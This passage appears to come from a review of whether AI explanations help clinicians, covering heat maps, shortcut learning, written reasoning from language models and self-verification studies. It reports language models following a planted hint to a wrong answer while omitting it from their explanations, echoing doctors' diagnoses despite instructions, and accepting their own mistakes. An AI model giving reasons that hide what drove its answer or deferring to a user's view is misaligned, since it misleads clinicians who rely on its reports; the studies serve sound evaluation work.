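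However, the study's design leaves other explanations open. All six radiologists saw the heat maps last, on their third reading of the same mammograms and after working with an unreliable AI, so they may have already learned to distrust it. The benefit also appears smaller in the researchers' statistical model, which adjusts for other differences. Its odds ratio of 0.56 would reduce a rate of 36.1% to about 24%, not 17.8%.

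The artificial errors may also have been unusually easy to spot. If the researchers changed only the recommendation, the heat map would still have reflected the model's original assessment. A radiologist might then have noticed that a worrying recommendation came with an unremarkable map. When a model makes a genuine mistake, the map and the recommendation come from the same calculation, so they are less likely to conflict. Ud Din and colleagues rated every study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, and this study, with only six readers, would get the same rating.

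An experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues also supports the use of heat maps. According to *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 points more accurate with heat maps than with an AI that gave no explanation. The article says the maps helped radiologists distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones, which an explanation must do to improve safety.

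These results may differ from those of Jabbour and colleagues partly because the studies involved different kinds of diagnosis. A radiologist can check a marked lung lesion or an outlined fracture by looking at it. Heart failure has several signs, some of which don't appear on an X-ray, so a bright patch on the image can't establish whether a patient has it. The studies also had different readers, and radiologists know far better than general hospital clinicians what a particular part of an X-ray should look like.

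### The brain-scan trial published in 2026

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, October 2026) reported on a trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The trial appears to be the published version of a study that Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) described in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. Both accounts describe 125 participants reading 50 head CT scans under the same three conditions in 2023.

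Fifty radiologists and 75 less specialized physicians and trainees looked for intracranial hemorrhage, which is bleeding inside the skull. They read every scan three times in separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction alone, and once with its prediction and annotations on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

Yesil's main result is that annotated advice increased accuracy, with an odds ratio of 1.84. A reader who is right 80% of the time would improve to about 88%. But the figure compares annotated advice with no AI, so it can't show how much the annotations added to the prediction. It also covers only cases in which the AI was right, so it can't show whether the annotations helped anyone notice a mistake.

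Gaube and colleagues give more direct evidence on underreliance. They found that annotated advice made participants less likely to reject correct predictions, and improved performance most on difficult scans that showed bleeding. This is plausible because an annotation can direct a doctor to a small bleed when she would otherwise have missed it and doubted the AI's prediction. If the AI misses a bleed, however, there is no annotation to help her find it.

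In the study, underreliance (rejecting correct AI predictions) also did more damage overall than overreliance (following wrong ones). This may be partly because the AI was right on 40 scans and wrong on only ten. A doctor who rejected 15% of the correct predictions would make six errors, while one who followed half of the wrong predictions would make five.

Annotations did not clearly save time either. Participants read a scan about 1.8 seconds faster with correct annotated advice than with no AI, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.071).

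The trial strengthens the case that annotations can stop doctors from dismissing real bleeds. It doesn't overturn the less encouraging results on wrong advice. The report is recent, but the participants read the scans between February and August 2023, shortly after Jabbour and colleagues finished their survey.

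## Whether written reasoning from language models helps doctors check a diagnosis

A language model might explain a diagnosis by writing that the patient is 70, has lost weight and has a lung mass with irregular edges, and that these findings suggest cancer. A doctor can check each finding against the scan and the record, and a false one gives her a reason to doubt the conclusion. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether doctors diagnose better with such reasoning than with little or no explanation, and their results seem to conflict.

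### Radiologists who did better with written reasoning

For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from the Image Challenge, a collection of teaching cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a patient description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

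The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group worked without AI, and the other three each saw a different format of output from GPT-4, a language model that can also process images. The first format, "standard output", was a single diagnosis with either no explanation or a very brief one that often just repeated the case description. The second was a list of five possible diagnoses, from most to least likely, with a short justification for each. The third was a chain-of-thought explanation, which set out step by step how the findings led to one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes in any of the formats.

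| | Short output | List of five diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists in the group | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Average length | 63 words | 209 words | 189 words |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% for its first choice, 80% for any of the five | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |

Only the group with step-by-step reasoning did significantly better than the 24 radiologists without AI (p = 0.001). It also did 7.2 points better than the group with the short output (p = 0.040), but the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points, so the benefit of the reasoning could be large or close to nothing. With so few radiologists in each group, a handful of unusually good ones could also have affected the result.

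At four words a second, a radiologist needs about 47 seconds to read the average step-by-step explanation and 16 to read the short output, a difference of about ten minutes over 20 cases. A gain of seven points would easily justify the extra time in difficult cases like these, but perhaps not on routine films that a radiologist reads in under 20 seconds.

### Whether the reasoning exposed the AI's errors

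Spitzer and colleagues think the advantage arose because the steps helped radiologists judge whether GPT-4 was right, so that they could follow its correct diagnoses and override its wrong ones. If so, radiologists who saw the reasoning should have followed fewer wrong diagnoses than those who saw the short output. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. For the list, it counts only GPT-4's first choice.

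| | Short output | List of five diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right, explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed GPT-4 about equally often whether they saw the reasoning (30.4%) or the short output (30.6%). Some of the wrong diagnoses in the short output came with an accurate explanation, and radiologists followed those only 25.0% of the time, so the short-output group followed a slightly smaller share of wrong diagnoses overall.

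The reasoning group's entire advantage came from cases in which GPT-4 was right. Based on the rates in the table and the size of each group, radiologists accepted a correct diagnosis in 340 of 460 readings with step-by-step reasoning (73.9%) and 320 of 480 with the short output (66.7%), a difference of 7.2 points. Part of this difference arose because GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases with the reasoning and 15 with the short output. The rest arose because radiologists accepted its correct diagnoses slightly more often with the reasoning (about 92% of the time, compared with 89%).

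The cases GPT-4 got wrong therefore added about the same amount to both groups' scores. The reasoning group had four such cases and the short-output group had five, so radiologists with the reasoning may have corrected a somewhat larger share. The researchers' interpretation could still be right, but four or five cases are too few to establish it.

The researchers also note that the correctness of an explanation had little effect on whether radiologists followed the AI. Radiologists accepted correct diagnoses 90.8% of the time when the steps were correct and 94.0% of the time when they were not. If they had been checking the steps, they should have hesitated more over the faulty ones. Judging by the published rates, 12 of the 20 step-by-step explanations contained an error, compared with five of the 20 short ones.

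Some of their adjusted analyses support their interpretation better. One adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct in each case, and the reasoning group still did better than the short-output group (p = 0.016). Its odds of a correct answer were about 1.65 times as high, which would raise a radiologist's accuracy from 70% to about 79%. This is evidence that the advantage came from more than GPT-4's one extra correct case. However, a 189-word argument has more room for mistakes than a sentence or two, so adjusting for faulty explanations may credit the reasoning group with overcoming errors that hardly mattered.

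Other adjustments weakened the result. When the researchers allowed for differences in the radiologists' experience, expertise and computer skills, the reasoning group's advantage over the group without AI rose to 15.1 points, but its advantage over the short-output group was significant only at the 10% level. The size of the advantage over the short-output group is unclear because the paper prints the same figure, 7.0 points, for two different comparisons. When the researchers allowed for decision time and the length of both the AI's output and the radiologists' answers, the reasoning group was 4.6 points ahead of the group without AI and only 2.5 points ahead of the short-output group. This adjustment may be too strict, since reasoning is always longer than a bare answer.

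The researchers also looked only at cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, in both diagnosis and explanation. Radiologists got 94.0% of these cases right with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the short output and 77.6% without AI, and the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. These percentages appear to come from only eight of the 20 cases, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. The high scores suggest that GPT-4 was right in nearly all eight. If so, the comparison barely tested how well radiologists catch its errors.

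The experiment would have needed a fifth group to settle the question. GPT-4 would have worked through each case step by step, but the radiologists would have seen only its final answer. If they had done as well as the group that read the reasoning, radiologists could have had the benefit without reading 189 words.

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning overrode about 70% of its wrong diagnoses, but they often replaced them with other wrong ones. Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so the group that saw the reasoning must have scored below 80%. Accepting right diagnoses accounted for 73.9 percentage points of that group's score, so the radiologists must have corrected fewer than a third of the wrong ones.

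### When the AI lists several diagnoses

In the radiology experiment, giving doctors a list of competing diagnoses hindered their checking. When GPT-4's first choice and its justification were both wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave that same diagnosis 80.0% of the time. The list might have been expected to help, because it resembles the way doctors already work and could remind them of diseases they have overlooked.

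The correct diagnosis was first on the list of five suggestions in 13 of the 20 cases and second in another three. In those three, a radiologist only had to choose the second suggestion over the first. In the remaining four cases, none of the five suggestions was correct.

The researchers suggest that a list of five options looks complete, which discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth. They cite older psychology research on fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways something can go wrong. That research suggests that people are less likely to notice a missing cause when the diagram lists more of the others. This could explain why radiologists stayed within the list, but not why they so often chose the first item. The order probably mattered too, since GPT-4 presented its first choice as the most likely.

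These results count against the idea that an explanation will help a doctor if it covers the alternatives as well as the AI's preferred answer. But the justifications were short, and a fuller comparison might still help. For example, it could explain which finding would distinguish pneumonia from a tumor, so the doctor could look for it.

### Physicians who did best with the prediction alone

The other experiment, which Orson Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, involved skin disease. It had nearly 800 participants, from lay people to primary care physicians, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's university department. The lay people decided whether a mole was cancerous. The physicians had the harder task of giving a differential diagnosis, a list of the diseases that could explain what they saw.

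In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe describes the four kinds of help participants received. One was a prediction with a confidence level and no explanation. The others added similar images, a heat map, or a plain-language explanation from a language model.

According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), physicians' accuracy improved by 25.8% with the prediction alone and by 17.7% with the written explanation. The difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the explanations did harm, but they also added no detectable benefit over the prediction alone.

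The written explanations may also have helped physicians recognize when they might be wrong. With the explanations, physicians' confidence corresponded more closely to whether their diagnoses were correct. In a clinic, a doctor who knows she is unsure can order a biopsy or send the patient to a dermatologist, but an experiment that scores only her diagnosis doesn't measure that benefit.

Lay people reacted very differently. When the AI was right, written explanations raised their accuracy by 13.4%, more than any other format. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with the written explanations and by 14.6% with the answer alone. If these figures are percentage points, the written explanations would raise lay people's average accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about 61% of the time.

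### Why the two experiments differ

The two results conflict less than they appear to. The radiologists' advantage with written reasoning was barely statistically significant and the physicians' disadvantage was not significant, so chance could have produced much of the difference. The experiments also differed in several ways that could have affected the results.

The radiologists had a patient's history as well as images. Written reasoning can connect a symptom with a finding on the scan, and a radiologist can check that connection against what she knows. A written explanation of a skin photograph can do little more than describe the image. DHInsights reports that many explanations in the dermatology experiment relied on ambiguous or visually unclear features. If a doctor can't tell whether a border is irregular, reading that it is irregular doesn't help her check the diagnosis.

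The form of the answer may have mattered too. The radiologists had to choose one diagnosis, so each had to decide whether GPT-4's answer was better than her own. A physician writing a differential diagnosis can add the AI's suggestion to her list without giving up her own, so she has less need for a reason to accept it.

The two groups of doctors also had different training. Radiologists specialize in reading scans, while primary care physicians see skin disease as one problem among many. The radiology experiment gives little support to the idea that specialists find it easier to tell good reasoning from bad, because the pattern was similar for radiologists with more and less experience. Among specialists working on cases in their own field, the gain over no AI was 13.0 points with the reasoning and 7.9 with the short output, close to the result for the whole sample.

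Expertise mattered more in the dermatology experiment, which included a wider range of people. Columbia DBMI reports that medical students, despite their medical knowledge, followed wrong advice noticeably more often than experienced physicians did. Xu suggests that experts compare the explanation with what they already know, whereas less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence. A hospital that tests an AI tool on its senior doctors may therefore underestimate the risk that its junior doctors will follow wrong advice.

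The experiments also differed in where the explanations came from. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 produced its diagnosis and reasoning together, and asking for reasoning can change the diagnosis. The radiologists' advantage may therefore have come partly from more accurate diagnoses. In the dermatology experiment, as Zewe describes it, the language model explained the AI's existing prediction in plain language, which couldn't make that prediction more accurate. A convincing explanation doesn't establish in either case that the stated reasons determined the model's answer.

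The predictions in the dermatology experiment came with a confidence level. If that figure is well calibrated, it quickly shows a doctor when to be careful, so a written explanation adds less. GPT-4's short output was a weaker baseline than a prediction with a confidence level, so it was easier for written reasoning to improve on it.

The radiology experiment used a version of GPT-4 from February 2024. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list of diagnoses might become more suitable as the AI becomes more accurate, because following its advice would then do less harm. But if wrong diagnoses become rare, doctors will have less reason to read a long explanation closely.

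### Before or after the doctor's own diagnosis

Xu and colleagues found that people deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. According to Columbia DBMI, this was true of both physicians and lay people, and physicians who began with the written explanation deferred especially strongly. Physicians' resistance to wrong advice evidently depended in part on having thought about the case first.

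Asking doctors for a diagnosis before showing them the AI's would therefore seem safer. The researchers recommend a similar approach, in which the doctor gives a first hypothesis and the AI then points out other conditions to consider. But a trial of diagnosis in internal medicine found no benefit from having the doctor go first.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US doctors an hour to work on up to six written cases. The doctors used a version of GPT-4 with special instructions for discussing a diagnosis. One group entered each case and saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, using ordinary resources such as medical databases, then entered the case and their answers. The AI then gave its own analysis, a summary of where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor, and a short critique of each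 diagnosis. These doctors then kept or revised their answers.

| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% | – |
| AI after the doctor's own answer | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI before the doctor's answer | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | – |

Whether doctors saw the AI first made no significant difference to their overall score, although the trial was too small to detect a gap of less than about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9% higher (p = 0.026). They also seemed slightly faster, but the difference was significant only after the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions.

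These results are compatible with Xu's. The AI in this trial was usually better than the doctors, so deferring to it would tend to raise their scores. Seeing the AI's output first can raise doctors' average score and still leave them less able to catch its errors.

Whether doctors should see the AI's diagnosis before or after giving their own depends on how accurate the AI is. In an invented example where each case has a yes-or-no diagnosis, doctors who see the AI's answer first follow 95% of its right diagnoses and 60% of its wrong ones. Doctors who answer first follow 88% of the right ones and 35% of the wrong ones.

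| | AI first | Doctor first |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' accuracy if the AI is right 90% of the time | 89.5% | 85.7% |
| Doctors' accuracy if the AI is right 70% of the time | 78.5% | 81.1% |
| Wrong diagnoses followed per 100 patients if the AI is right 90% of the time | 6 | 3.5 |

With the more accurate AI, doctors are right more often on average when they see its answer before giving their own, even though they follow more of its mistakes. The two arrangements are equally accurate when the AI is right about 78% of the time. A hospital might still prefer to have doctors answer first if the wrong diagnoses they accept from the AI do more harm than the ones they make themselves, for instance because nobody looks at the case again.

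Earlier research also gives a reason not to consult the AI last. Spitzer and colleagues cite a trial in which suggestions improved general practitioners' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterward. Once a doctor has settled on a diagnosis, she may dismiss a correct alternative as readily as a wrong one. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, however, doctors who answered before consulting the AI did change their minds afterward. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look at the case.

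The AI's second opinion was also not independent of the doctor's. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis 48% of the time when the AI had seen them, but only 3% of the time when it had not, even though the researchers had instructed it to disregard the doctor's input. This is probably because developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

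A doctor who shows an AI her list of possible diagnoses before it gives a second opinion may take its agreement as confirmation when it has partly repeated her list. The software could avoid this by analyzing the case before it receives her answers and comparing the two only afterward, so that each is an independent check on the other.

The trial can't show whether the written analysis itself was useful, because no doctor saw the AI's diagnoses without it. In one case, though, a doctor could catch a mistake because the analysis included a specific claim that she could compare with the record. The AI had stated that the patient had a fever, and she objected that the case did not mention one. The recorded temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F.

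### How written reasoning persuades

Many statements in a written explanation are much harder to check than a temperature reading. Zewe reports that lay people in the dermatology experiment found vague or generic explanations more convincing. A vague statement that a mole looks unusual fits almost any mole, so a reader is unlikely to find anything wrong with it.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* offers a theory of why people defer to step-by-step reasoning in particular. Phrases such as "first, I identify" and "I revise that assumption" resemble a person thinking, so readers come to believe the software can reason. That belief alone doesn't make them defer, since they don't defer to every person who can reason. They defer when they also believe the software knows more than they do.

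At that point, a reader may stop weighing the AI's view against her own evidence and simply defer to it. The paper cites an earlier study in which clinicians saw explanations that contradicted known medical facts. An explanation should help clinicians notice such flaws, but some of them concluded that the model must have information they lacked.

The theory fits the lay people in the dermatology experiment better than the doctors in the radiology one. Radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning followed about the same share of its wrong diagnoses as those who saw the short output. They should have followed more if such reasoning generally made doctors defer. This result is still compatible with the theory, since an experienced radiologist has less reason to think the software knows more than she does. If the theory is right, junior doctors and specialists working outside their own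 field would defer more. Zewe reports a similar pattern in the dermatology experiment, where the people who deferred most to the AI were those who did worst without it.

Treating the AI as a colleague isn't a reliable sign of deference either. Doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues thanked and complimented the AI more often when they had answered first, but Xu and colleagues found less deference in that arrangement.

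*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* recommends that developers use step-by-step reasoning to make a model's answers more accurate but discourage people from asking for its reasons. The evidence on doctors doesn't support going that far, and doing so would also have hidden the mistake about the fever. A narrower approach would be to show the doctor only the claims she can check against the scan or the record, each linked to the relevant image or entry, without the argument that connects them.

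## Whether the explanation shows what the imaging model relied on

A clinician can compare an explanation with the scan to see whether it describes the patient correctly, but this comparison doesn't show whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what determined the model's output. An explanation that looks sensible to a clinician is called plausible, whether or not it is faithful.

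Suppose a model gives the man with a cough and a fever a 70% score for consolidation because of the small letter "R" that technicians at one hospital put on their films. A heat map that highlights the letter is faithful but implausible, so the radiologist will distrust the score. She will probably accept the score if she sees an unfaithful but plausible map that highlights the lower right lung. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, the plausible map is more worrying because nobody can tell it from a faithful one by looking.

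If the man does have consolidation there, the misleading map does him no harm. But it gives the radiologist confidence in the model, which may be wrong about the next patient if the letter on that film is different.

### How software computes a heat map

A neural network computes a score from the brightness of all the pixels in an image. A pixel's gradient is how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The simplest saliency maps color each pixel by its gradient. However, when the score is close to its maximum, small changes in brightness barely affect it, so even the pixels that raised it can have gradients near zero.

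A method called Expected Gradients reduces this problem by comparing the patient's film with other films. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used it to examine models that detect COVID-19. The score for pixel *i* is:

φᵢ(x) = average of [ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ]

Here x is the patient's film, x′ is a comparison film, f is the model's output and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The software works through these steps:

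1. It picks a comparison film at random. DeGrave and colleagues used films from patients without COVID-19.
2. It blends the two films. If α is 0.3, the blend is 30% patient and 70% comparison.
3. It calculates the gradient for pixel *i* in the blended film.
4. It multiplies the gradient by the difference in that pixel's brightness between the two original films.
5. It repeats this with other comparison films and other blends, then averages the results.

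If a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 in the patient's film and 0.2 in the comparison film, and the gradient averages 0.5, the pixel's score is (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.5, or 0.3. All the pixels' scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this film and its average output for the comparison films.

The formula gives one number for each pixel. The network combined that pixel with its neighbors into edges, textures and shapes, but the number does not show which ones. High scores over the lower right lung could come from consolidation or from the fine grain that a particular scanner leaves in its images. The map also depends on the comparison image. If a marker looks identical in every film, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, and the marker gets no color however much it affects the output.

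Grad-CAM maps are coarser because they use the network's last image-processing layer. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used a network in which that layer divides the film into a seven-by-seven grid. On a film 35 cm wide, each cell is 5 cm across, large enough to contain a small nodule, two ribs and a wire. Software usually smooths the cells into a patch of color, which makes the map look more precise than it is.

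### Models that recognized the hospital

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the diagnosis in the training data but has no medical bearing on it. Zech and colleagues looked for shortcuts in pneumonia models using 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

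| Source of training films | AUC on new films from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

Most of the combined model's large apparent advantage came from telling the hospitals apart. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of films showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH, so ranking the films by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the combined model on each hospital's films separately, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as the models trained at one hospital. Another network identified the source of more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai films.

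The drop in Indiana is not conclusive by itself, because only 39 of the Indiana films showed pneumonia and curators labeled them by hand, while software labeled the films from the other two sources. A further experiment gives better evidence. The researchers built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each of the two training hospitals. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the model did about as well in Indiana as on new films from the training hospitals. When it was roughly ten times as common at one of them, the model did better on films from those hospitals but not in Indiana.

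This mistake was even easier to make with COVID-19. Developers trained many early models on COVID-19 films from one set of sources and films without COVID-19 from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a model with 408 COVID-19 films from journal figures and websites, and NIH films for comparison. It lost half of its predictive performance on films from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Training on the Spanish films instead did not solve the problem, although they all came from one region. Simpler networks failed in the same way.

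*Evaluation of deep learning for COVID‐19 diagnosis* reports a more extreme failure. When the healthy films came from a new database, one model classified practically all of them as COVID-19, though it still recognized 96% of the COVID-19 films. It had probably learned to identify healthy films by features of the old database rather than by the appearance of the lungs.

Other specialties have similar problems. Some models for pneumothorax, or air around the lung, respond to the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. In dermatology, rulers and surgical skin markings can predict melanoma, probably because doctors measure and mark the lesions they already suspect. Some losses of performance are smaller. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes a study of prostate MRI in which changing the scanner manufacturer or protocol reduced AUC by an average of 0.05.

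### What heat maps revealed and what they could miss

DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps to find several of the COVID-19 shortcuts, which is good evidence that the maps can be useful. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted the "L" and "R" markers, arrows added for publication, and the edges of the film.

The researchers then tested whether the markers affected the model's predictions by swapping them between a film with COVID-19 and a film without it. The model's odds for the disease rose about a millionfold in the film without COVID-19 and fell to about 1/280 in the film with it. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a film also raised the odds, because patients in the two sets of films had been positioned differently.

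A radiologist reading one film cannot run such an experiment. She may see that the map highlights a marker, but she has to guess how much the marker contributed. In films where the map highlighted only the lungs, she would have had no warning that the model used markers in other films.

Some shortcuts have no specific location in the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used models designed to detect a particular difference between groups of images, and found that films with and without COVID-19 in COVIDx, a public dataset, differed in sharpness and contrast. A diagnostic model could pick up a difference in sharpness from the lungs themselves. Even a faithful heat map would then highlight the lungs and look reasonable. The same tests found no such shortcuts in three datasets assembled by medical professionals, so careful data collection can prevent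 this problem.

A map can also be largely independent of what the model has learned. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes a test by Adebayo and colleagues, who gradually replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers and recomputed its saliency maps. The maps should have changed completely, because the network no longer contained what it had learned. But the maps from several widely used methods stayed similar, apparently because they mostly traced edges and textures in the image. Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, since a map can change with the network and still be wrong about what the network used.

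Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines tests whether the maps locate lesions, not whether they show what the model relied on. In the mammography study that the same review cites, the brightest point of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the outlined lesion only 41% of the time. The figures for two related methods, Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM, were 30% and 35%. The maps were poor at locating lesions, but they may still have been faithful to the model, which could have been using something outside the lesion. A map that does highlight the lesion may also misrepresent what the model used.

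A better test of faithfulness is to remove the highlighted areas and see whether the model's score falls as expected. Researchers rarely apply any formal test. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a survey of 490 radiology studies published between 2016 and 2021. Of the 179 that used explanations, only one formally measured their quality. In 2026 there was still no accepted standard for doing so, which leaves hospitals without a good way to compare the explanations in two products.

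One alternative is to build the explanation into the diagnosis. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2023), the earlier of the two melanoma experiments, used a model trained on 3,611 images in which dermatologists had marked recognized signs of melanoma or harmless moles. The model looks for each sign and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two signs of melanoma. The dermatologist can see the name and location of each sign, so she doesn't have to guess what a bright patch means.

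The rule makes the last step of the diagnosis faithful by design, with no apparent loss of accuracy (81%, compared with 80% for a standard model). But the network still has to detect each sign, and it could do that partly from a ruler or a skin marking. Chanda and colleagues report that their model focused on the lesion much more than the standard model did, but they measured this with Grad-CAM, so the result is only as reliable as Grad-CAM's maps. Their model's reasons also overlapped with clinicians' reasons about as much as clinicians' reasons overlapped with one another, which is evidence that the explanations were plausible. Even so, clinicians did not follow fewer wrong predictions when they saw the explanations (67.9%, compared with 63.0% without them, a difference that chance could explain).

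### Whether written reasoning reflects what drove the answer

A language model can both locate and name a finding, but its written reasons may not be what produced its answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused the answer, so reading it closely isn't enough to tell. Researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes too.

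*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave up to five reasons for its answer and quoted the words in the question that supported each one. The researchers blacked out one of these quotations at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer.

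This doesn't mean that 90% of the reasons were false. A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia from a fever, a cough and consolidation would still diagnose it without the cough, even though the cough was one of her reasons. Afolabi and colleagues accept that deleting one item at a time understates the influence of the reasons. They also argue that the deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones. But each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers to correct, and overall accuracy fell slightly because the deletions spoiled more answers than they corrected.

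Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi ran a similar test on six models with 150 exam questions in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026). Removing a concept the model had cited changed its answer 23.3% of the time. The rate was 21.2% when the original answer was right and 39.8% when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that models often reach right answers by shortcuts and then add medical reasons.

A simpler explanation is that easy questions tend to contain several clues to the same answer, so losing one matters less. The deletions did change fewer answers on the easy questions. Some changes may also have been random, since the least consistent model gave the same answer only 73% of the time when the researchers repeated a question word for word.

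Hints are a better test because the researchers know what changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues added a line stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74 to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it about half the time but followed it about as often as the others did.

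Real patient records don't state the answer quite this way, but referral letters often name a suspected diagnosis. If the model repeats that diagnosis and lists medical reasons for it, the doctor will wrongly think she has a second opinion. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the GPT-4 system was likewise much more likely to list a doctor's diagnoses after it was given them.

Explanations can leave out medical facts as well. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) measured how much each fact about a patient affected a model's answer and compared this with how often the model's explanations mentioned that fact. In one question, the patient's mental state on arrival was among the facts that affected the answer most, but the explanations rarely mentioned it. A doctor who checked every stated reason would not have discovered this omission.

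Some of the evidence on images is more favorable. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) tested two medical vision-language models, which take an image and a question and produce a written answer. They changed one detail in a model's own written reasoning, such as the side or the severity of a finding, and had the model continue from the altered text to an answer. The answer changed to match the edit in 73.5% of eligible cases for one model (LLaVA-Med) and 61.6% for the other (MedGemma), so the reasoning usually affected the answer.

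These results don't contradict those of Afolabi and colleagues, who altered the question rather than the reasoning. They are only partly reassuring, though. The models followed a false statement about the image even though they still had the image, so an early mistake in the reasoning could carry through to the diagnosis. Their answers also followed edits that swapped left and right in the reasoning less reliably than any other kind of edit. A radiologist might therefore read reasoning about the left lung that ends in an answer about the right lung.

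Asking a model for reasons can also make its answer worse. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) found that vision-language models often answered medical image questions less accurately when they reasoned step by step than when they answered directly. But GPT-4 was slightly more accurate with reasoning in the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, so a hospital can't assume that asking for reasons will raise or lower accuracy.

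### Models that check their own answers

If clinicians struggle to check a model's reasoning, the model might check its own answer first. This approach assumes that checking an answer is easier than finding it, as it is with a route through a maze. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on medical images in *Verification Mirage*. They had six vision-language models answer questions from five datasets, then showed each model its own answer in a new session and asked whether it was correct.

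The models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, and their verdicts were wrong about half the time overall. The odds of a model accepting a mistake were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the mistake was its own rather than another model's, even after the researchers allowed for some models being more lenient and some mistakes being more convincing.

To find the cause, Jin and colleagues replaced the image with a similar one. The models still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70.4% of the right ones, so many verdicts depended little on the particular image. When the researchers hid the original answer and had the model solve the problem again, it repeated the same or a compatible mistake 79.0% of the time, so checking an answer had become a second attempt at the problem with the same weaknesses.

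Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% after five rounds in which the models revised their answers using their own feedback.

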